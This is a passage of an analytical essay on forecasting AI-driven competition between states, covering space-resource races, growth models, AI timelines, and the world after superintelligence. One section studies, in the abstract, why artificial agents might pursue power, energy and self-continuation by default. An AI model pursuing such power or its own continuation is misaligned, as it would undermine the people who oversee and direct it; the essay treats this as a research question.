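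A rival with identical machines that started five years later would still be in the slow phase when the first state finished, and would get well under half of Mercury. On these assumptions, a fairly short head start could decide who controls most of the energy in the inner solar system, although the rival would have about 25 years to notice the mining and object to it.

Armstrong and Sandberg then calculated that the collectors could launch probes towards every reachable galaxy using at most six hours of the Sun's output. That figure assumes self-copying machines that weigh 30 grams. With 500-tonne machines, which are closer to a detailed design from 1980, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output. The two researchers wanted to show that aliens could easily have reached us, and they assumed that people could build self-copying machines within a few millennia.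 They estimated what physics permits but did not predict when it would happen.

A probe sent to another star can leave later than a rival and still arrive first if it is faster. Covering ten light years takes 20 years at half the speed of light and 12.5 years at 80% of light speed, so the owner of the faster probe can wait up to 7.5 years for better engines and still win. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) found that when two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can take everything, because it can send a faster probe to every target.

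Surprise and better planning can change this result. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes straight to a destination 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. Its weaker rival's probes would take 361 years to go directly, but the rival gathers resources from nearby stars first and reaches the destination after 214 years. The stronger group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

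All of this assumes that whoever claims resources first can keep them. If not, arriving first is worth much less. Sandberg reasons that an owner could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would gain nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that star systems would be easier to defend than to attack.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) examines what happens when nobody can enforce property rights and each star goes to whoever lands first. Colonists who stop to enjoy their resources fall behind those who spend them on more and faster probes. At the frontier, each colony launches many probes, and on average only one succeeds in founding another colony. The race can therefore consume much of the resources at stake. In a standard contest model, where each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending, two equal rivals together spend half the value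 of the prize.

Sandberg doubts that the waste would be so large. Probes that fly very long distances need few generations, which gives selection less time to favour the fastest colonists, and the colonists spend little energy on speed compared with the energy they can reach. But Sandberg agrees that states should settle the rules early, because states can't enforce them across great distances. Hanson (2008) likewise argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate at a crucial time.

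Hanson's model also gives a reason to expect the interstellar race to start late: in the cases he could solve, colonists do best to wait until growth at home slows down. A state whose economy doubles every year has better uses for its energy than a probe that arrives in twenty years. For forecasts about the next several decades, the solar system matters much more than other star systems.

### What the Outer Space Treaty permits

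The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is the main law on claims in space. Article II forbids states to appropriate any part of space, including the Moon, by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. Article I lets every state use space freely and requires free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

A state can still gain a lot without claiming territory. Under Article VIII it keeps ownership of whatever it lands or builds, so it could cover a valuable site with its own equipment while denying that it owns the ground. Other states may visit its stations if they give notice and allow visits in return, but this right covers only stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, not collectors that orbit the Sun. A state can't avoid the rules by acting through companies, because it must authorise and supervise what they do.

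Under the Outer Space Treaty, a state that expects its project to interfere harmfully with other states' activities must consult them first. Those states can also request talks, but they cannot veto the project. Any party can leave the treaty with one year's notice. If a leading state's capability doubled every two months, it would become 64 times as capable during that year.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty does not say who owns minerals after they are mined. The Harvard Crimson's *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race* (2026) reports that the space lawyer Michelle Hanlon considers it too vague to settle disputes over lunar territory. It also has no court or enforcement body, as Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) explains. The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for lunar missions, are not binding and don't amend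 the treaty.

Countries are already forming groups for lunar exploration. Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Takes #2* counts 76 signatories of the Artemis Accords and 13 members of the International Lunar Research Station, which China and Russia lead. Only five countries have landed on the Moon. A United Nations working group is drafting principles for the use of space resources, as Ünüvar (2026) explains in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*. The working group published a consolidated draft in September 2026 and planned six meetings before the next formal session in April 2027, but the principles won't be binding.

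Weak law could still affect the outcome. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if a grab for resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. An open claim of sovereignty would clearly break the present treaty, but it is much less clear that a gradual build-up of equipment, the more likely method, would do so.

### What stays scarce in the meantime

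Until machines can build more machines quickly, states will compete for inputs whose supply grows slowly. Next year's supply of advanced chips depends largely on factories that already exist, so a rival can't have the chips that another country buys. If the supply doubles over the period a government plans for, the table's row for a doubling applies, and the acceptable risk is 46%. Two governments could still compete fiercely over chips even if both expect a thousandfold expansion eventually.

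Electricity may become the tighter limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other inputs. At the growth rate they gave, 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years. The price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, which helps, but a data centre also needs land, a grid connection and permission to build.

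Minerals are scarce mainly in the short run. People have used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, aluminium and silicon, so the long-run supply is ample. But a country that loses its supplier of refined rare earths may need years to open its own mines and refineries. Capable robots could shorten that time, but manufacturers would have to build the first ones using the existing supply chain.

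A leader that understood this first could buy the best sites before others knew their value. MacAskill and Moorhouse list exclusive deals for places to generate power, control of rare earths and chip materials, and solar farms on the high seas. A host country can tax or seize a site on its land, so buying land sites gives a lasting advantage mainly when they are at home, in an ally's territory, or somewhere the leader can protect.

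These inputs also have to work together. A country with enough chips to use ten gigawatts of electricity, but only six gigawatts available, can run only six gigawatts' worth of chips. More chips won't help until it builds more power stations. If its rival has plenty of electricity but too few chips, export controls on chips would hurt the rival badly, and new power stations wouldn't help it. It is better for a forecaster to ask which input limits each country, and how many years it would need to get more of it, than to add up each country's assets, because a total hides these limits.

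## Projecting trends through a change in the rate of growth

AI could change how fast a country can build power stations or chip factories partway through a buildout, and so change how long the buildout takes. In the example of countries A and B, B never caught up because A's growth jumped from 2% to 10% in year 10. A forecaster in year 0 would have needed a way to judge how likely such a jump was, when it might come and how large it might be. Some forecasters start with economic history, the longest record they have.

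### Two readings of growth history

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fitted a series of growth modes to estimates of world output going back two million years. Within a mode, the economy doubles at a steady pace, and the pace jumps when a new mode takes over.

| Mode | Fitted doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
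| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If the next jump in the growth rate is as large as one of the last two, the world economy will double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson concluded that a growth mode with a doubling time of about two weeks or less could arrive within the next century.

The result depends heavily on the 6.3-year doubling time, which corresponds to growth of almost 12% a year, a rate the world economy has never sustained. At 3% a year, the economy doubles in about 23 years, and the same two ratios then give a new doubling time of five to eight weeks. Two jumps are also very few to generalise from. Because the method includes no cause for the next jump, a forecaster can't use it to predict which country would enter the new mode first.

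David Roodman drew a single smooth curve instead. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, Roodman used the equation

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output, and the data determine s and B. Davidson's equation for two rival countries is the case where B is 1. Roodman's estimate of B was roughly a half, which means that the growth rate rises by about 40% each time output doubles. Output on such a curve becomes infinite after

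1 ÷ (B × present growth rate) years

Roodman added random shocks to produce a range of futures, and the median date for infinite output was 2047. Output cannot become infinite, so he took the result as a sign that this kind of growth is unstable and could end in an explosion or a collapse.

With B at a half and growth at 3%, the formula has the world economy reaching infinity in 2086, 67 years after 2019. To get there by 2047, the economy would have needed to be growing about 7% a year in 2019. The curve therefore implies that an economy of today's size should grow about twice as fast as it does. It fits the long acceleration before the twentieth century much better than it fits the past fifty years, when larger incomes no longer led to larger families.

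In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubted the acceleration itself, arguing that the figures for ancient times are mostly guesses, so a good fit to them proves little. The US Census Bureau's collection of published estimates, for example, puts world population at 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BC and 5 to 20 million in 5000 BC. Over those 5,000 years, the population may have halved or grown twentyfold. If it grew twentyfold, it doubled roughly every 1,160 years, close to Hanson's rate for farming, and there was little acceleration to explain before the industrial revolution.

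Garfinkel also objected to the inference, arguing that a single jump in the growth rate around 1800 fits the more reliable data about as well as a law of ever-faster growth, and that such a jump need not happen again. This seems right. Growth may still explode once machines replace workers, but the support for that comes from growth theory and hardly at all from Stone Age data. History does give forecasters a reason not to rule out a large change in the growth rate.

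### Counting the years without AGI

A forecaster can ignore growth rates and ask how long people have tried to build AGI without success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. After n years of failure, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

1 − (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of getting it in the next 25 is 1 − 71/96, or 26%.

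The rule needs almost no information, which is its appeal, but the answer changes with the year in which the forecaster starts counting.

| Counting from | Years without AGI | Chance in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1843, Ada Lovelace's notes on a programmable engine | 183 | 12% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 26% |
| 2012, the breakthrough in deep learning | 14 | 63% |

Laplace's rule also starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year, which was unreasonably high for 1956. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson preferred first-year chances between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the 26% drops to 6%.

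Counting effort instead of years raises the estimate. If researchers put three times as much work into AI over the next 25 years as over the past 70, those 25 years count as 210 average past years. Laplace's rule then gives a 75% chance of success within those 25 years.

All of these figures rest on only one fact about AI, which is that nobody has built AGI yet. The 26% would be the same if the best AI system of 2026 could barely play draughts. A forecaster who thinks today's AI is ten times as likely to exist in a world that gets AGI within 25 years as in one that doesn't should multiply the odds by ten. That turns 6% into 40%, 12% into 58%, 26% into 78% and 63% into 94%. The starting date still matters, but less than this judgement about present AI, and few people who follow the field closely would put the factor near one.

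### The bomb as a precedent

Forecasters often predict how states will behave by reasoning from one past case, usually the atomic bomb. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The lessons don't agree, for example on secrecy. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard had at best limited success in getting colleagues to keep fission research quiet. Toby Ord inferred from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals would stay close behind even a very secure AI project. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can do harm by damaging the trust that states need to cooperate.

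Ord's inference is relevant to how long a lead would last, but it depends on people doing the research. Kokotajlo expects far fewer leaks once AI systems do that work.

Two cases from nuclear history, both involving the United States and the Soviet Union, also support opposite predictions about an agreement between the United States and China. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to Boudreaux and colleagues in Hatz's review, because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded after each superpower had become able to destroy the other. A forecaster who reasons from the first case will expect talks to fail while one side is ahead, and one who reasons from the second will expect them to succeed once neither side can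 win.

Comparisons with other technologies lead to different conclusions. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI with combat aircraft, where a small fleet of the newest generation can beat a larger fleet of old ones. If AI is similar, the lead matters in every generation and the race has no natural end. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, a follower is fairly safe as soon as it can destroy a few cities, however many warheads its rival has.

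Hatz defends the nuclear comparison by arguing that differences can be instructive too, for instance when they show that a policy which worked for uranium would fail for software. This is a good reason to study nuclear weapons, but a weaker reason to base forecasts on them. The review covers only works that had already chosen the nuclear case, so it can't show that the choice was right. A forecaster would do better to ask the same question using several comparisons and put less confidence in any answer that changes with the comparison.

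### A century in a decade

A third approach is to assume that the rate of growth changes and work out what would follow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and people walk on the Moon in 1929. If politics speeds up equally, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours.

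Politics probably wouldn't speed up as much as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing the same century of technology at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. A forecaster can apply this by listing the events in an ordinary forecast and separating those that AI could accelerate from those that depend on people. The first American–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear arms, for example, lasted two and a half years. If talks still took that long while technology moved ten times faster, the treaty would cover weapons that were 25 years out of date at the earlier pace of progress. The order of events can also change, since a weapon that would have arrived after a treaty might now arrive before it.

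To assess whether a century of progress could fit into a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model in which ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work. As a result, progress ten times as fast takes far more than ten times the effort. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year.

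They then compare this with the growth of AI. Companies' computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows about 4%. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or roughly ten million-fold in a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the projected growth is still about a thousand times larger.

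That margin is less comfortable than it looks, because extra thinking may stop helping once laboratories are full. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that average progress matters, so a century of advances in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for little progress in particle physics. This works for forecasting how much technology arrives in total. But a defence ministry usually wants to know about one technology, such as missile defence, and a century of progress in mathematics may not bring missile defence even ten years closer if it still needs hundreds of flight tests.

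### Extending a trend in what AI can do

Compression starts after AI can do the research, so a forecaster who wants a date has to look at how AI itself is improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the longest coding task the model can usually complete, counted by the time a human would need. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later estimate of about three and a half months for recent models, and plots the trend continuing at the old pace, at the new pace, or at the new pace until it slows again.

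A horizon of one hour grows to about 35 hours after three years at the old pace. It grows to 116 hours after one fast year followed by two at the old pace, and to about 1,250 hours after three fast years. Only the last projection reaches 167 hours, a month of human work, which METR treated as a rough threshold for economically transformative AI.

The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* describes how the AI 2027 forecasts started from the same trend. The forecasters asked experts how fast horizons would double and what horizon a superhuman coder would need. They then allowed for the trend to speed up or slow down, added the delay before companies release a model, and ran simulations. The median dates for a superhuman coder were October 2027 for one forecaster, December 2028 for another and January 2032 for a separate group.

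The estimate of the required horizon was the weak point. One forecaster's range went up to 1,200 years of human work, because success on METR's tests might be a poor guide to success in a real company. There may also be no threshold, since people who can plan a one-year project can usually plan a two-year one. If AI learns the same general skill, its horizon could grow superexponentially, and the doubling time would no longer be useful for projecting it.

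### Modelling what drives the trend

In December 2025 the group replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which tries to represent why AI improves. It runs in a loop:

1. Forecasts of computing power and of the number of human researchers go in.
2. The model combines human programmers with AI agents to get the total amount of coding work.
3. Coding work, computing power for experiments, and skill at choosing experiments determine how fast AI software improves.
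4. Better software and larger training runs produce more capable AI.
5. More capable AI does a larger share of the coding and chooses better experiments, which feeds back into steps 2 and 3.

The simulations draw their inputs at random and produce a spread of dates for each of several milestones. The first milestone is the "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

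The dates have moved a good deal.

| Revision | Change in the forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About three years later | Less speed-up of research expected before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Earlier | Time horizons grew faster than the model had assumed |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New ways to estimate when full automation of coding arrives |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher expected in 2027 | Probably new evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research |

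The August revision dealt with the unknown horizon by relying mainly on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The modellers have a clearer idea of how much uplift would mean full automation. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings and therefore about 21 months.

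Kokotajlo's inputs are uncertain. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling about every two months. If those answers are accurate, only five months remain. An earlier METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought that was too low. Starting from 1.2 with a five-month doubling time gives 33 months.

In one of METR's *Notes*, from February 2026, Thomas Kwa simplified the model to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Two careful versions of the same model, produced within a year of each other, gave noticeably different dates. A forecaster should probably treat the size of the revisions as the minimum uncertainty in any single date.

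A defence ministry faces two further obstacles. The dates are based on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so they leave out any agreement or law that slows it. The model also follows the leading company and includes no second state that could copy, catch up or attack.

Clancy and Naugle do include a rival in their model, a causal-loop diagram whose arrows show whether an increase in one thing raises or lowers another. A country's AI depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. When demand for any of these exceeds capacity, the country invests in more, but the new capacity arrives after a delay. Growth therefore follows an S-shape, fast at first and then slowing as the country reaches its limits. Foreign chips and workers can postpone the slowdown. A threatened country tries to raise its own limits and lower its rival's. On 1 March 2026,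 for instance, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

The chart is good for finding things a forecast has left out, such as a water shortage or a missile attack. But it contains no numbers, and Clancy and Naugle leave simulation to later work. The directions of the arrows alone often aren't enough to determine who wins. Sytsma's "scaling wall" and "flywheel" cases, for example, have the same arrows, and only their strengths determine whether the follower catches up.

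### A break in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which gave forecasters a live test of trend projection. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

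A forecast made at the start of 2026 by extending the old trend would have been badly wrong within months. It is much less obvious which trend to extend now.

| Assumption | Fall in loss per year | Fall over five years |
|---|---|---|
| The old rate returns | 0.022 | 0.11 |
| The average since late 2022 continues | 0.047 | 0.24 |
| The new rate continues | 0.156 | 0.78 |

The middle row fits an explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the flat stretch understates the underlying rate, the steep stretch overstates it, and the average over both is the best guide. The fast rate can't last indefinitely in any case, because some text is impossible to predict, which sets a minimum below which loss can't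 fall.

The break could also be partly an artifact. The dataset is small, and in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays, but doubts, Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. The size of the break also depends on the method. METR's estimates range from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

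Loss matters to a forecaster of national power only as a sign of what AI can do, and it is an imprecise one. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, which also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that two broad indexes of capability show no break at the time of the break in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long reasoning, which can raise test scores while loss hardly changes.

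AI capabilities had already begun improving faster before 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to models trained to reason. This is a sensible way to choose between a straight trend line and a bent one, but it needs data from after the bend, so it can confirm a change in the growth rate but not predict one.

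### One step up or a growing acceleration

Long-range forecasts depend heavily on whether progress has moved to a faster steady pace or will keep getting faster. METR investigated Anthropic and found that its capabilities had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research labour this implies. Growth in computing power contributes part of the progress, so software must have improved more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps two to three times. If labour and computing power matter equally in research, that speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour, since the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up. Ideas also get harder to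 find, which brings the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Cotra writes that if that speed-up causes further speed-ups, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The public can't check much of the underlying evidence, because METR removed most of what it found most informative from the published report.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* explains the same trends differently. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and then held steady. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credits AI programmers with OpenAI's jump, since they were still poor at coding in 2024, so both companies may have got a one-time speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, there is no reason to expect another doubling soon.

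*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than Davidson had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the view that a lack of computing power prevents any such gain, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

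The two readings also lead to different forecasts of the gap between rivals. Suppose a leader and a follower each improve by 10 points a year on some index, then the leader's pace doubles a year before the follower's does. The gap widens by 10 points during that year and then stays constant. A forecaster who extended the trend from the middle of that year would predict a gap 100 points wider after a decade. If the boost instead comes from AI improving AI, the gap could widen by even more than 100 points, because the leader's pace would keep rising before the follower's had begun to. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so their curves don't show when a similar jump might happen in China.

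## Reasoning about the period after superintelligence

Trends in AI progress can help a forecaster guess when superintelligence will arrive, but they are little help in predicting the decades that follow, because nobody has data from a world in which machines are the best thinkers. Vinge claimed in a 1993 essay that prediction fails once superintelligence arrives, and wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

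In the same essay, Vinge nevertheless expected that a post-human world would still have plenty of uses for machines of about human ability, for instance as parts of larger systems. He later narrowed his claim in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), a reply to comments from thirteen people that Hanson had collected for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. There he said only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, which left the form of the post-human world open. Hanson found little to object to in that wording. He had already pointed out in the same exchange that there is a "vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

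Governments already act as if some things about the world after superintelligence can be predicted. If nobody could predict anything about it, a government would have no reason to prefer winning the race to losing it.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses chess to show what a forecaster can still know about a smarter agent. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't do that, but they knew it would try to win and could expect it to beat nearly everyone.

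Suppose a spectator gives a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible chess moves, and a second machine picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue also suggests a strength that the spectator missed, while one from the random machine is probably a blunder.

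Chess ratings put numbers on this. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

of the available points. That is 91% for a lead of 400 points and 99% for a lead of 800. As the gap grows, the stronger player's moves become harder for the weaker one to foresee, while the result becomes easier.

World politics is harder to forecast than the chess game for two reasons. Everyone knows that Deep Blue's goal is checkmate, but a forecaster may have no idea what goals a superintelligent system, or the government directing it, will have in 2060. The formula also gives 50% when the players are equal, so the chess case would not help predict whether the United States or China would come out ahead if they had equally good AI.

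### What physics allows

However intelligent a machine is, it can't create energy or send a signal faster than light. On the figures given earlier for sunlight, the number of times human energy use can double before it equals the Sun's entire output is about

log₂(10,000) + log₂(2.2 billion) ≈ 13 + 31 = 44 times

Very fast growth in energy use has to be brief. If energy use doubled every year, it would match all the sunlight reaching Earth after 13 years and the Sun's whole output after 44, which is roughly the service life of a submarine. At 3% growth a year, those 44 doublings would take about a thousand years, so an ordinary forecast can ignore the limit. Growth beyond the Sun's output would require energy from other stars. The volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of the time since it set out, so after a hundred years that volume can't grow by more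 than about 3% a year.

The speed of light also limits central control. A signal needs at least 0.074 seconds to travel from Washington to Beijing and back. A machine that thinks a million times faster than people could do about 21 hours of human thinking in that time, so it would have good reason to leave many decisions to local copies of itself.

The known physical limit on computation is too loose to help forecasters much. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3 × 10²⁹ bits a second, far more than present chips could. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle do more computation with the same power.

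Practical obstacles such as waste heat would slow growth well before these limits do. Physics also says nothing about who will own the energy.

### Means that suit almost any goal

Almost any plan is more likely to succeed if the planner continues to exist and has plenty of energy, money and computing power. Philosophers call these convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final aims would all have reason to pursue them. If the argument is right, a forecaster can predict some of what a superintelligent agent will do without knowing its final aims.

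Tarsney (2025) tested the argument formally in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* by imagining an agent that always picks the option with the best expected result by its own standards, which are drawn at random without favouring any outcome. In this framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If an option widens the range in every direction, as extra energy or money roughly does, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept some risk to get it.

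Real choices are seldom so clear, because most close off some possibilities while opening others. One of Tarsney's proofs uses an example that can be illustrated with ten possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| Chance that the agent gets an outcome it likes | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
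|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

A government faces a similar choice between a veto in an alliance and more influence over what the alliance does. Neither option simply gives it more power than the other, so a forecaster who doesn't know the government's aims can't say which it will choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

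The convergence argument is stronger when an agent could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power serves almost every goal, so most agents would be tempted to seek it unless doing so required large sacrifices or they could already expect most of what they wanted. The argument therefore applies more strongly to a leader close to a decisive strategic advantage than to one of several evenly matched powers. Tarsney doesn't calculate how often an agent would seek power when it would probably fail and suffer heavy losses for trying, which is the case that matters most for predicting war.

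People who agree about means may still disagree about ends. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers the hope that superintelligent advisers would settle moral disputes. People with different values agree today that health and wealth are good, partly because both serve many purposes. Once everyone has plenty of both, they may want very different things, and the more they are able to do, the further apart their goals could become. If that is right, it matters who holds power when superintelligence arrives, because better advice would not lead every government to the same goals.

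### Who lasts under competition

Even if most agents don't seek power, the few that do may end up with most of the resources. Selection arguments are therefore about which agents would survive and grow, regardless of what the typical agent wants.

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a useful starting point, the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, any agent can copy what another does to gain influence, even if their values differ. Someone who wants to make people happy can gather energy and build defences just as a rival who wants to make paperclips would, and they need to differ only in how they finally use what they gather. If the assumption holds, starting shares persist, so a bloc with 60% of the world's resources at the transition would still have about 60% of the influence long afterwards.

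This rule also requires that size bring no advantage. In Davidson's growth equation, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one even when both do the same things, so the smaller one could not keep up by copying.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts the assumption for a different reason. In "Can goodness compete?", a July 2025 talk, he argues that some values are an advantage in themselves. His extreme example is a locust-like agent that wants only to grow and consume. Unlike an agent that wanted to do something with the galaxy, even fill it with paperclips, it would burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

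A small growth advantage takes a long time to matter. An agent that starts with 1% of all resources and grows 1% a year faster than everyone else needs about 460 years to reach half of the total. If it grows 10% a year faster, it needs about 48 years. Selection can therefore be decisive over centuries but barely noticeable in a forecast for 2060, unless AI makes the differences in growth very large.

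Carlsmith separates this problem from ordinary arms races, in which both sides would prefer to spend less. An enforceable agreement can stop an arms race because both sides would gain from stopping, but it can't restrain an agent that wants the race for its own sake. The rivalry between the United States and China looks mostly like an ordinary arms race, which leaves room for agreements.

Some milder cases on Carlsmith's list do apply to states. One competitor may refuse to lie or may need to protect fragile humans, while another may rush ahead without reflecting. For example, a government that requires a human to approve every military decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. It could match the rival's speed only by giving up the human control it wanted to protect.

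Carlsmith thinks that human workers would be uncompetitive with advanced AI at almost every job in the long run, but that human values might still be competitive. Parents can hire a guard to protect their children without being good at fighting themselves. In the same way, people could direct AI systems that are better than they are at every kind of work.

The obvious remedy for harmful selection is to restrict competition, perhaps by banning locust-like agents or limiting military build-ups. Carlsmith favours a good deal of restriction but finds it frightening, because it would require great foresight and strong central control. Restriction may also be less necessary than he fears. A commenter on the talk gave about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and estimated that leaving locust-like agents unrestrained would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value.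 Carlsmith is wary of such confidence about space warfare.

There may not be a single scale of competitiveness. As Carlsmith says, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A forecaster who wants to predict outcomes from selection therefore has to know what kind of contest the survivors will face.

### Arrangements that could last

Competition might also end in a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain. The definition covers both an elected world government and a dictatorship, so a forecast of a singleton does not specify how people would live under it.

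Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by William MacAskill, describes how AI could preserve such an order. A government could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and build every military and police robot to obey that constitution. It could store copies of the AGI in many places so no single attack would destroy it. If later versions began to drift, the government could reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

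Two states could use the same method without either ruling the world. They might agree on a treaty and build their armed forces' AI systems to obey it. Each would need to verify that the other had done so, which nobody can do reliably today.

MacAskill argues that a future regime might last indefinitely, even though no empire or constitution has, because the reasons past ones ended may no longer apply. Rulers die, their heirs want different things, and new inventions upset old arrangements. But a digital ruler need not die and could design successors who share its values, and inventions might become rare once a society had discovered nearly everything useful. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) adds that a short period of secure power can lead to a longer one, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

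The compounding formula for repeated risks shows when this works. Suppose a world government has a 2% chance of losing power each year.

| Chance that the government still holds power after | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk stays at 2% a year | 36% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| Risk halves every 20 years | 52% | 45% | 45% |
| Risk halves every 20 years but never drops below 0.1% | 52% | 31% | 0.3% |

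Lock-in is permanent only if every source of risk keeps shrinking, including those the government hasn't thought of. If there were even a 0.1% chance each year that an undetected flaw in the enforcing AI would bring the government down, it would eventually fall. In a 50-year forecast, though, accounting for the lock-in argument raises the government's chance of survival only from 36% to 52%.

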